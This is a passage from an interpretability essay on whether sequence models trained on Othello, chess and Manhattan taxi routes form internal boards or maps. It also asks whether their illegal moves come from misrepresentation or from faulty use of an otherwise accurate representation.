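| 1,500 | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 99.6% | 95.0% |

Success and accuracy rise together, as we would expect from Lee and Calder's condition, although training also changed much else in the network. No row clearly marks the point where a map begins. As early as 1,500 updates into training, the average activations for an intersection gave exactly the right set of legal turns 87% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the most common set. At that stage the network could distinguish kinds of intersection by their legal turns, but it couldn't yet reliably tell apart two intersections of the same kind.

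## Errors in the internal board of Othello-playing networks

With the taxi networks, researchers had to work out whether a poor match meant an inaccurate map or no map. In networks that play Othello, they can also create an error by changing the network's internal record of one disc, then check which moves the network makes. The errors these networks make on their own are rarer and much harder to explain.

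Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

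A record of moves reveals less about the position in Othello than in chess. The record directly shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of each disc depends on the moves made since it was placed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a black disc placed on E5 three moves ago, which may no longer be black because one move can flip discs along several lines at once.

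### Learning from lists of moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues created Othello-GPT for *Emergent World Representations*. They gave it games as lists of squares, without the board, the disc colours or the rules. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc had its own token. One version learned from about 112,000 human championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers then checked whether each version's most probable next move was legal at every step of games that neither had seen.

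| Network | Most probable move illegal | Squares misread by the best non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The network trained on random games can't have reached this result by memorising games. Another version, trained without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

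The two columns of errors measure different things. A probe error of 1.7% is about one square per board, yet the top move was illegal only once in 10,000 positions. Most of the misread squares, whether the error was in the probe or the network, evidently made no difference to the top move. This is to be expected, because the test requires only one legal move, and a board with a few wrong colours will usually still have some moves that are legal on the real board.

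### Putting a false board into the network

The probes suggested that the network had a board, and Li and colleagues tested whether it used one.

1. They gave the network a partial game and used the probe to read its internal board, B.
2. They chose one square and a new state for it, which defined a board B′ that differed from B only there.
3. They adjusted the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe read B′.
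4. They ran the next layer, adjusted its activations in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
5. They compared the moves legal on B′ with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting illegal moves and missed legal ones as errors.

They did this for 1,000 edited boards that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones. With it, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The lists of predicted and legal moves are equally long, so each illegal move included means a legal one left out, and errors come in pairs. With the edit, the predictions must therefore have been exactly right for at least 940 of the possible boards and 970 of the impossible ones. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, later reported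 near-perfect results from simpler edits along the directions of linear probes.

Beckmann and Queloz retell Li's comparison of the network to a crow that sits outside a window while two people play Othello and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves of its own. The players find that seeds on its perch are arranged like the discs on their board. When they rearrange some of the seeds, the crow next calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

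After the rearrangement, the seeds no longer match the game. The edited network's internal board doesn't match it either, which is why it makes sense to say that the network misrepresents the position. The network received the same list of moves as before, so the actual position hasn't changed. If the edit turns a white disc on E6 black on the internal board, the disc in the game is still white, but the network predicts moves that would be legal if it were black. This kind of edit would be impossible if the network had no internal board.

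The results on impossible boards also count against one wrong-target explanation, that the network's state records only which moves usually follow a given sequence. If that were true, the network should predict moves poorly for positions that no sequence can reach. It did at least as well on those boards as on reachable ones, so it was probably using the states of individual squares.

The experiment shows what a false board would do, but not whether false boards cause the network's ordinary illegal moves. It also suggests that a false record has to last for several layers to do harm. In one published example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and at the next layer the probe read its original colour again. The network had apparently recomputed the disc's colour from information that the edit hadn't touched. The change lasted only when they repeated the edit in later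 layers. But when they started editing at the very last layers, the probe read the new board while the predictions still fitted the old one, presumably because too little computation remained to use the change.

Even a lasting error may not be serious, in Cummins's terms, because it may have no effect on whether a move is legal. A move that traps discs along two lines is still legal if the record of one line is wrong. Li and colleagues changed discs one at a time to see which of them a prediction depended on, and found that spoiling one of several lines did not remove the move.

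### Which discs the record gets wrong

Li and colleagues sorted their probe results by how long each square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were less accurate for squares that had just changed, and for squares that had stayed the same for many moves, than for those in between. The researchers infer that the network takes time to record a change and later starts to lose that record. Either could produce a false record, but the probe might also have been worse at reading those squares. The "mine" and "yours" probes also lose accuracy towards the end of the game.

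The errors probably concern colour more than occupancy, because a disc never leaves the board once placed. Li and colleagues did not break the errors down by square. A researcher who did so would first need to check that the games were balanced across openings. *From States to Dynamics* found that its collection of random games had lost part of one opening when the file was truncated. By symmetry, each of the four openings should account for 25% of games, but that one accounted for 10.8%. Probes fitted to such a collection could look worse on one side of the board for reasons unrelated to the network.

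The record also changes from layer to layer while the network processes a single move. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, applied probes at every layer and saw the record of many squares swing towards one state and back. They traced one swing to a rule in the first two layers. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule pushes the records of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Because the rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, it sometimes pushes in the wrong direction. In those cases the network settled on the right colours only in later layers.

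The design of transformers helps to explain why the network would work like this. A person following a game updates the previous position after each move, but a transformer can't, because at each layer attention retrieves only what the network had computed at earlier moves by that layer. The finished board for move 19 therefore comes too late to help compute the board for move 20. One reader made this point in a comment on the post, and another noted that updating the board move by move takes up to 60 steps, while the network has eight layers. The network may not be able to do much better than apply rules that are usually right and correct the errors later.

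The early, wrong record of B4 may not be a misrepresentation. It would be one if later layers used it as settled fact. If they use it as one piece of evidence among several, its content is closer to "probably theirs", which can be a reasonable estimate even when the disc turns out to be "mine". The clearer cases of error are records that are still wrong in the layers that select the legal moves.

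### Does a patchwork of rules add up to a board?

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network works out the board using many independent local rules rather than one compact method. They found a similar collection of local rules in how the network chooses moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs on a particular diagonal with one's own disc at the end. For 75.2% of these patterns, a single neuron in one of three later layers responded almost perfectly, either to that pattern alone or to a small group of patterns that make the same move legal.

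Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the squares, to predict the neuron's activity. The trees predicted activity well (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. The network continued to find legal moves when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but got much worse when they removed the neurons instead.

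If hundreds of unrelated rules each deal with a few squares, the network may have no single internal board that could be right or wrong about the position. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a general version of this picture, in which a network's competence is often spread over fragments that are reliable locally but not unified by a small set of principles.

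But the rules that produce a record are separate from the record itself. A map whose sheets were filled in by several surveyors using different methods can still have a street in the wrong place. Shea's criterion, for example, is whether later processing uses the relations among the parts, and in Othello it apparently does. A typical rule neuron responds when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", so its response depends on how three records fit together. Singh and colleagues also found that trees fitted to the network's own record of the squares worked about as well as trees fitted to the true board.

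Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post also questioned whether a patchwork is the opposite of an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves runs through a long series of local checks. If a machine carried out all the checks at once, an observer who saw only the machine could mistake them for a set of unrelated rules. That seems right, so the patchwork is weak evidence against a general method, though it isn't evidence for one.

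The network's internal board can be wrong. Because a patchwork of separate rules produces the board, we should expect errors to be local and to recur wherever a rare arrangement of discs falls outside the rules that usually handle it. The board might even show a position that no game could produce, since nothing keeps the rules consistent with one another. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's few illegal moves may come from such edge cases, but they leave the question for later work.

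Some errors may not involve the internal board. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played. These could help predict legal moves, because a corner is rarely available early in a game, but they would sometimes make a wrong move more likely even if the internal board were accurate. Singh and colleagues removed the neurons for one pattern in positions where that pattern made a move legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% in positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore matter, but the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in most of the positions where their pattern made it legal, which suggests that the network also has other ways to predict it.

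### One list of moves and two boards

A network can also have the right information about the discs but apply the wrong rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on an unlabelled mixture of two games, ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs in a line change colour. In another, trapped discs leave the board, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

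The networks used much the same format to represent the board in ordinary Othello and in a variant with different rules for flipping discs and choosing moves. A probe fitted to ordinary Othello could edit the internal board for the variant almost as well as a probe fitted to the variant itself. This is further evidence that the internal board is more than a by-product of one set of rules.

Many move sequences are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant that flips only the outer discs, but produce different boards in the two games. A disc might be "mine" in one game and "theirs" in the other. The correct prediction is a mixture of the moves legal in each game, weighted by how likely each game is. A record that assigned that disc to only one player would be wrong in one of the games. Chawla and colleagues found that the network kept some information about both boards, and that its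 records for the two games differed most for the squares where the two boards most often differ.

They also found a small circuit, running from the fourth layer to the fifth, that determines which game's rules the network follows. When they pushed the activations at the fifth layer towards the variant, the network shifted towards moves that are legal in the variant, but the accuracy of the variant's board hardly changed, even for the disputed discs. When they disabled the circuit, the share of probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. A researcher who saw those moves might suspect a wrong board, but the push at the fifth layer shows that the choice of moves can change while the board hardly changes, which would be faulty use of the board.

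The variant in which discs leave the board gave a different result. Its games soon diverge from ordinary Othello: of 20 million, only about 19 are expected to still be legal in both games by move 10. For those rare move lists, the network in effect represented the ordinary board. Probes read that board correctly for about 99% of squares, but the variant's board for only 67%. Some of the shortfall could come from the probe, since these games are so unlike the ones used to fit it. But pushing the second layer towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%, so at least part of the problem was in the network. If someone were playing the variant, the network would represent the wrong board, though ordinary Othello would be a reasonable guess given its training.

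### Networks trained on championship games

The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games is a better source of natural errors, because its top move is illegal in about one in 20 positions. Its internal board is also less accurate. The best probe misread about six squares per board, compared with one for the version trained on random games and 16 for the untrained network, so the championship version still represents part of the board. When Li and colleagues changed discs in this internal board, the network's predictions changed too, but they published no separate score for how well these edits worked. The predictions also depended on many discs that had nothing to do with legality, as we would expect if the network were predicting strategic play.

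Vafa and colleagues studied the championship network in 2024, and Cao and colleagues summarise two of their findings. The network sometimes treated identical boards as different states, predicting a move after one opening but rejecting it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

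A network that computed the board from the rules should handle a substituted move as well as any other. The breakdown suggests that this one relies on familiar sequences. The near-zero probability it gives a move is weaker evidence, because training on expert games produces the same result for illegal moves and unpopular ones. Cao and colleagues take the results to mean that a network can play legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly while mostly memorising sequences. That claim is too strong for this network, which did neither almost perfectly in Li and colleagues' tests.

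The network had far fewer championship games to learn from, so its errors may not come only from the nature of those games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on different amounts of each kind of game. These are the rates at which GPT-2's top move was illegal when it was trained from random weights and tested on the kind of game it had learned from.

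| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 120,000 (the full championship set) | 5.6% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 13.6% |
| 2 million | not tested | 10.4% |
| The full random set | not tested | under 0.1% |

With 20,000 games of each kind, networks trained on championship games made fewer illegal moves than those trained on random games. Training on the full championship set also gave a lower rate of illegal moves than training on 2 million random games. This was true of all seven models, with or without earlier training on language. The likely reason is that expert games resemble each other, so a popular move is usually legal and a network can find it without an accurate internal board. Random games lack this similarity, and a network needs a huge number of them before it almost stops making illegal moves.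 A low rate of illegal moves on expert games is therefore weak evidence of an accurate internal board.

Error rates rose sharply when Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row. For models trained on the full championship set, they went from 3.3–13.7% to 21.9–37.2%. For the GPT-2 in the table, two independent 5.6% chances of error would give a rate of about 11%, but the actual rate was 28.1%. One explanation is that the network's own first move takes it into positions that experts seldom reach. That can't fully explain the increase, because models trained on the full random set also got worse, from under 0.1% to 2.8–6.2%, and no legal position should be especially unfamiliar to them.

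### Recognising an illegal move

Cao and colleagues looked more closely at illegal moves in the network trained on random games. They let it generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random according to its own probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. They also plotted the probability that the network gave to illegal moves as the games went on, which reached 7.1% at move 58. A caption describes this as the probability for the next move, but according to the paper's appendix it is cumulative, meaning the chance of at least one illegal move up to that point. (It is lower than 11.5% presumably because games dropped out of the average after their first illegal move.)

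This figure isn't comparable with Li and colleagues' 0.01%, which counts only cases where the most probable move is illegal. If a network gives each of ten legal moves a probability just under 10% and spreads the remaining 0.2% over illegal moves, its top move is always legal. But if it draws 58 moves from those probabilities, it has about an 11% chance of making at least one illegal move. The rising curve also doesn't show that the network gets worse late in the game, since a cumulative probability tends to rise even if the risk per move stays the same.

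Cao and colleagues divided illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap no opposing discs, and moves that would be legal only if it were the opponent's turn. They took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and fitted linear probes to the activations at that move. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another, which classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal classes, was right 78% of the time and did worst on moves to occupied squares. They also built a detector that needs no labels and flags unusually small changes in the activations from one move to the next. It did better than chance, but at the threshold they chose, it also flagged 37% of legal moves.

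The researchers inserted these illegal moves themselves, so the probes show that the network's activations reflect a violation once it is in the input, but not why the network would make such a move. Similarly, a person's ability to recognise grammatical mistakes when reading doesn't explain the mistakes they make when writing. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work.

Still, the classes could help with diagnosis, because different faults should produce different violations. The lists don't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the board that a player had no move and that the same colour plays twice. If it missed a pass, it would swap "mine" and "yours" on every occupied square, and should then predict moves that are legal only for the other player. If it recorded one disc's colour wrongly, it should instead predict a move that traps no discs. Cao and colleagues left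 out the positions where a player has to pass, which would most directly test the first prediction.

### The diagnosis for each network

The edited network counts as misrepresenting the board because the researchers know which disc is wrong and the network's moves follow the false record. The untrained network counts as having no representation of the board, since no training has given its states a function.

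The network trained on random games has an internal board and uses it, so its rare illegal moves could result from misrepresentations. They could equally result from faulty use of the board, especially late in the game, when the network seems to have an easier way of finding legal moves. A researcher could test this by taking the hundred or so generated games that contain an illegal move, correcting any misrepresented disc just before that move, and checking whether the move becomes improbable. Faulty use is known to be possible in the networks trained on two games, since Chawla and colleagues could change which rules the network followed while leaving its board almost untouched.

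The championship network is the hardest to diagnose. It has a partial board that affects its predictions, so it doesn't lack a representation altogether. But in unfamiliar positions, its board may be distorted, almost absent, or fairly accurate but less influential than familiar sequences of moves. The published results fit all three explanations, and each may be true of different moves.

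## Illegal chess moves and whether the internal board causes them

The championship Othello network was hard to diagnose because its illegal moves could have come from an inaccurate internal board or from an accurate one that it didn't use. In chess, researchers have tried a more direct test, decoding the network's board just before an illegal move and checking whether the move would be legal on that board. If the network misrepresents the position but otherwise follows the rules, the move should be legal there.

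A network's moves alone can't show whether an internal board causes them. Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, trained the language model GPT-2 on English descriptions of about 23,000 chess games, then drew a diagram linking squares by the moves the model generated. The diagram looked much like a chessboard, so they concluded that the network had an accurate latent representation of one. But most moves in human games join squares that are close together, so a network that had only learned which moves are common would produce a similar diagram.

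*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a cleverer way to use the network's output. The researcher stops a game record just after a move's starting square, such as f1, and checks which destination square the network predicts. If the piece on f1 is a bishop and the network predicts g1, it may have lost track of the piece's type. If it predicts g2, where White still has a pawn, it may have lost track of the pawn. This method needs no probe, but it infers the board from the same output that we want to explain, so it can't show whether the network's internal board is wrong or the network is using a correct board badly.

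### Would the move be legal on the decoded board?

In the earlier bishop example, the network plays f1g2 even though its bishop has moved from f1 to c4. A probe could find any of the following.

| Decoded board | f1g2 on that board | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with f1 empty | Illegal | Faulty use, or a board that plays no part in choosing moves |
| Wrong, with a white bishop on f1 | Legal | Misrepresentation |
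| Wrong, with f1 empty but a black knight on the wrong square | Illegal | The network may misrepresent the knight, but this doesn't explain the move |

None of these results is conclusive, partly because a probe can correct the network's mistakes or add its own. Some illegal moves will also be legal on an incorrectly decoded board by chance. Suppose the network moves its king to a square that a black rook attacks. If the probe misses the rook, the move is legal on the decoded board, whether or not the rook is missing from the network's internal board. The more pieces the probe misses, the more often this will happen.

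The test therefore needs a baseline. A researcher could collect the probe's errors from other positions at the same stage of the game, where the network moved legally, and copy them onto the position where it didn't. The share of illegal moves that become legal on these boards estimates how often a fit is luck. Let b be that share, s the share that fit the actual decoded boards, and c the share that a wrong board really caused. If every move in c fits its board, then

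s = c + (1 − c)b, so c = (s − b)/(1 − b).

If 14% of illegal moves fit the model's wrong internal board and 10% would fit by chance, wrong boards caused only about 4% of illegal moves. If only 1% would fit by chance, wrong boards caused about 13%.

The test can also miss a real misrepresentation. If the probe correctly detects a phantom bishop on f1 but also wrongly shows White in check, f1g2 will usually be illegal on the decoded board, even though the phantom bishop caused the model to play that move.

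### Where edits to a chess board work

Karvonen's experiments are good evidence that a chess network can use its internal board. His 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and his 16-layer network 99.8%. Memorized games don't explain these rates, since none of the 100 games he checked matched a training game beyond the tenth turn. When he deleted a piece from the 8-layer network's internal board, the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 41.0% to 90.4%.

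That result came from editing several layers. Karvonen also edited each layer of the smaller network on its own.

| Layer edited | Moves legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer worked almost as well as editing several layers. Editing the eighth made almost no difference, presumably because no layers remained to compute new moves from the altered board. Editing the first layer did worse than no edit. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes find very little information about the board after a chess network's first layer, so this edit probably damaged activations that did not yet represent the board.

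Karvonen also found that bad moves needn't come from an inaccurate internal board. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network scored 16.7% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, compared with 69.6% from the normal starting position. A probe for the players' skill classified 99.4% of a sample of these games as low-skill. When Karvonen added a direction for high skill to the activations, the score rose to 43.2%. The network evidently still had a usable record of these positions and had been playing badly partly because it was imitating weak players. Imitating weak players can't explain illegal moves, however, because their recorded games contain only legal ones.

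### Twenty-four networks and five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. A single illegal move after a legal sequence proves that a network isn't sound, so they chose its opponent's moves to try to cause one.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 12 layers each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. Some networks were trained to predict the next token. Others were trained to spread their probability evenly over all the legal tokens, which teaches them the difference between an illegal move and a terrible one. Half of each group were also trained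 jointly with a linear probe that reads out the board.

In ordinary games, the networks trained on the three largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Each network then played Black from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. It failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. These are the failure rates for two of the networks trained only to predict the next token.

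| White plays | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| The legal move that makes some illegal reply most probable | 97.2% | about 39% |
| The legal move that gives the board probe the largest error | 54.1% | about 6% |
| The legal move that the network finds least probable | 51.6% | about 7% |
| A random legal move | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The legal move that the network finds most probable | 17.2% | 28.7% |

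The network trained on random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary play. At that rate over 70 moves, it would make an illegal move in only about 9% of games. The opponent that looked for illegal replies got one in almost every game, and did about as well against most of the 24 networks.

The main exceptions were networks trained to predict the next token in the large sets of Stockfish and human games. But their apparent soundness depended on familiar positions. When games started with 60 random moves, the strongest opponent's success rate against the human-games network rose from about 39% to 86.4%. Balogh and Jelasity think these networks usually avoid errors by steering play towards games like those they were trained on.

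Against the strongest opponent, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted the end of the game in 50.2%. Many networks also began failing suddenly after move 150, the maximum length of the training games, especially those trained to spread their probability over the legal tokens. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board. However, the networks follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never reached the later places. A network with a good method of tracking the board could still fail there because it can't process the input properly. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this part of the design matters, since some networks of the newer LLaMA design, which handles place in the sequence differently, continued to make legal moves beyond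 that point. But the 24 LLaMA networks they trained were even less sound overall. The strongest opponent succeeded 65.9% of the time against the one that learned next-token prediction from human games, compared with about 39% for its GPT-2 counterpart.

### How many errors fit the decoded board

The opponent that tried to mislead the probe provides the test described above. If the network chooses its moves from the decoded board, errors in that board should produce moves that are illegal in the game but legal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity found this in 2.3% to 57.5% of cases, depending on the network, and in 14.4% for the next-token network trained on 10 million random games.

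Their paper defines this ratio in two incompatible ways. In the caption, it is the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but in the body text it is the share that are also illegal there. They conclude from the low ratios that this opponent didn't succeed by causing errors in the network's internal board, which follows only if the caption is right. The probe accuracies also support the caption. The 2.3% comes from the network trained jointly on human games and next-token prediction, whose probe read almost every square correctly in ordinary play. If the decoded board is nearly perfect, almost every illegal move is also illegal on that board, so 2.3% makes sense only as the share that are legal.

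The ratio is higher for networks whose boards are harder to decode. The table covers the six networks trained only to predict the next token. Its accuracy figures come from ordinary games and exclude squares that the probe correctly reads as empty.

| Training games | Accuracy on pieces | Errors legal on the decoded board |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 60.1% | 38.6% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 74.7% | 30.5% |
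| 2 million random | 78.6% | 27.9% |
| 10 million random | 88.1% | 14.4% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 88.6% | 18.1% |
| 16 million human | 91.8% | 19.3% |

We would expect roughly this pattern if the networks with less accurate boards were using them to choose moves. But we would also expect it by chance, since a board with more mistakes makes more illegal moves look legal. Balogh and Jelasity give no baseline to separate the two explanations. Chance is a serious possibility because their probes tended to read occupied squares as empty. Networks trained on random games also had particular trouble with king moves, and an illegal king move often looks legal when the probe misses an attacking piece.

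The low figures may understate how often illegal moves fit the decoded board, because they seem to be shares of all failures, including false endings. In the 14.4% case, the network failed in 541 of 1,000 games. The published breakdown lists 134 illegal moves and 382 false endings, which leaves 25 failures unexplained. No whole number out of 134 gives 14.4%, but 78 out of 541 does. The ratios for the other three networks trained on those games are also possible as shares of all failures but not of illegal moves alone. A false ending could fit the decoded board, for example if the board showed checkmate, but if none did, the 78 fits would make up about half of the illegal moves or more. Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion is therefore much less secure for this network than the 14.4% suggests.

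This conclusion is more secure for the networks that learned to report the board. The one trained jointly on next-token prediction and 10 million random games had a ratio of 5.1%, or 27 of its 528 failures. Even if all 27 were illegal moves, they would be only about 19% of the 145 illegal moves it made, so most of its illegal moves were illegal on the decoded board too. The 2.3% figure is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because that network failed in only about 45 games and the figure therefore represents a single failure.

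### Reading the board after the move has been chosen

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the networks. They base this on the low ratios, the weakness of the opponent that misled the probe, and a comparison of gradients, but they didn't test it by editing activations. For the comparison, they calculated which direction of change in the last layer's activations would most affect the error in the next token, and which would most affect the error in the decoded board. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular.

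However, both the probe and the gradients concern the last layer. From there, the network turns its activations into token probabilities in essentially one linear step. That is too little computation to work out legal moves from a board, so if the network uses a board, it must do so earlier. We should expect nearly perpendicular gradients at the last layer whether the network chose its move using a board in the middle layers or never used a board. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

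Karvonen's layer-by-layer edits show that editing only the last layer can be misleading. The fifth-layer result shows that the internal board affects the moves. But when the eighth layer of his smaller network was edited, 42.5% of moves fit the altered board, compared with 41.0% without an edit, so a researcher who had edited only that layer might have concluded that the board did nothing. In Othello too, edits that began at the very last layers changed the board decoded by the probe but not the predicted moves.

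The probe also reads the activations only after the previous move is complete, when the network is about to choose the start square of its own move. The network chooses the end square one token later, from activations that the probe never reads. If the network illegally moves a bishop along a rank, its internal board may have been wrong only at that later token. Researchers have a reason to avoid such tokens because, as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* points out, there is no clear true board partway through a move, but avoiding them leaves the choice of end square untested.

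The probes probably cause some of the errors in the decoded boards. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as black or white, although Nanda and colleagues had found that, in Othello, a linear probe more easily learns labels relative to the player about to move. Without joint training, the probe on the human-games network misread about two squares per board. Karvonen's best probe on his 8-layer network, trained on the same collection of games, misread a little over half a square per board on average. The networks and notation differ, so the labels and the choice of layer may explain only part of the gap. Still, an opponent that looks for the probe's largest errors will tend to find positions where the probe misreads the network, and there is no reason to expect the network to make illegal moves in those positions.

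Joint training has a similar weakness as a test. It rewards the network for making the board readable at the last layer, and the network can do this by producing a board there that it doesn't use to choose its move. Legal moves may therefore not become more common, even if the network uses another board representation in earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity are right that this kind of training is a poor way to prevent illegal moves, and that the last-layer board doesn't determine the move. But their results don't rule out an earlier board that does.

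Karvonen's results, and the edits that Davis and colleagues made to a 12-layer chess network, make it likely that similar networks use such a board. To find out whether it causes illegal moves, a researcher could run the test suggested for Othello, correcting the board just before an illegal move to see whether the move becomes improbable. In chess, this would require probes at every layer and at both tokens of a move, with the corrections made in the middle layers. One step should be enough to correct all the wrong squares, because edits along linear directions can be added together, as Lee and colleagues note. For comparison, the researcher would make edits of the same size to squares that were already right. If these made the illegal move improbable just as often, the effect couldn't be attributed to correcting the board.

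### An accurate board that nothing uses

If these experiments found a network with a nearly perfect internal board that never affected its moves, it wouldn't be obvious whether that board was a representation.

Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, argue that a representation can have content that the system can't currently exploit. They think any theory of content good enough for cognitive science has to allow for this, and that teleosemantic theories can't. For example, someone might buy a map to find the station and only later learn to read its contour lines. It seems natural to say that the map showed the height of the hills all along. They suspect that philosophers have overlooked such content partly because they confuse representation with indication, the relation smoke has to fire.

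Shea holds that a structural correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it. He discusses an imaginary driverless car that Cummins described in 1996. As the car moves, its wheels pull a slotted card past a pin, and the bends in the slot steer the car around a track with matching bends. Shea argues that the car exploits the match because it uses distances along the card to keep track of how far it has travelled. If the car instead detected its location at every moment and set the pin accordingly, the card would match the track just as well, but the car would not exploit the match.

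Shea can also explain how new uses arise. If rats' brains were insensitive to the co-activation of place cells, that co-activation could not be the basis of an exploitable correspondence, but it would become one if later processing grew sensitive to it. On his view, learning to use a structure can give it content, whereas for Cummins and his co-authors the structure may already have had that content.

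If a network normally uses its board but ignores it for one move, the mistake can count as faulty use on both views. The views differ only when the network never uses the board. If unexploited content is possible, the board can still represent the position accurately, and the network fails to use it. On Shea's account, the board has no content that could guide the moves, so the diagnosis is closer to absent representation, however well the probe performs.

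Joint training complicates this because the network is also trained to report the board, and feedback on that task shapes its activations. Shea could say that these activations represent the board for the reporting task, even though they contribute nothing to the moves. A probe fitted after training doesn't support the same claim, because the network itself was never trained to report the board.

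Shea's requirement seems more useful for diagnosis. Without a restriction like it, a network with random weights might count as representing the board merely because a powerful probe could work out the position from its activations. Unexploited content is more appealing for explaining learning. If a researcher retrained only the later layers and illegal moves quickly became rare, the accurate board in the earlier layers would be part of the reason. Shea can accept that explanation too, by treating the earlier board as a resource that had not yet acquired content. On either view, making the unused board more accurate would not prevent illegal moves unless the network also learned to use that board to choose its moves.

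## An accurate street map and a taxi model that still goes wrong

The chess studies did not correct a network's internal board just before an illegal move to see whether the move would disappear. Researchers have run the equivalent test on TaxiGPT, the network that predicts a taxi's turns through Manhattan. Their results challenge an earlier explanation that its mistakes come from an incoherent internal map.

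### A map drawn from the network's routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built their training data from New York taxi journeys and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride became a sequence of tokens: the origin, the destination, a list of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, and an end token. The networks never received coordinates or a map. Some learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths with noise added to the street lengths, and some from random walks. The later dispute is mostly about the large network trained on random walks.

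The taxi model did very well on the usual tests. Almost every move it ranked first was legal, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time. But a program can predict legal moves without tracking anything. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

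Vafa and colleagues drew the map that the network's routes implied. The network generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and an algorithm traced each route on the real map. Whenever a route made a turn that matched no street, the algorithm added a street labelled with that direction, choosing the endpoint that allowed the most later moves in the route. The resulting map had streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled northwest that faced east, and streets that passed over other streets. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

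They also checked whether occasional slips could explain the tangle. About 20% of the network's rides were invalid, so they took valid rides and changed one move in 20% of them. The map drawn from these rides was much closer to the real one. (An invalid ride need not contain an illegal move. In a later run of the same test by Beckmann and colleagues, 19% of rides missed the goal but only 8.5% included an illegal move.)

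This control rules out isolated slips, but not errors in the network's record of the taxi's position. After a single changed move, the rest of the ride usually follows real streets from the next intersection, so the algorithm needs to add only one short false street. If the network's record of the position jumps to an intersection several blocks away, its later moves will fit the streets there, and the algorithm must join the two places with a street that doesn't exist. An accurate map combined with a wrong position could therefore produce many of the flyovers.

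### Compression and detours

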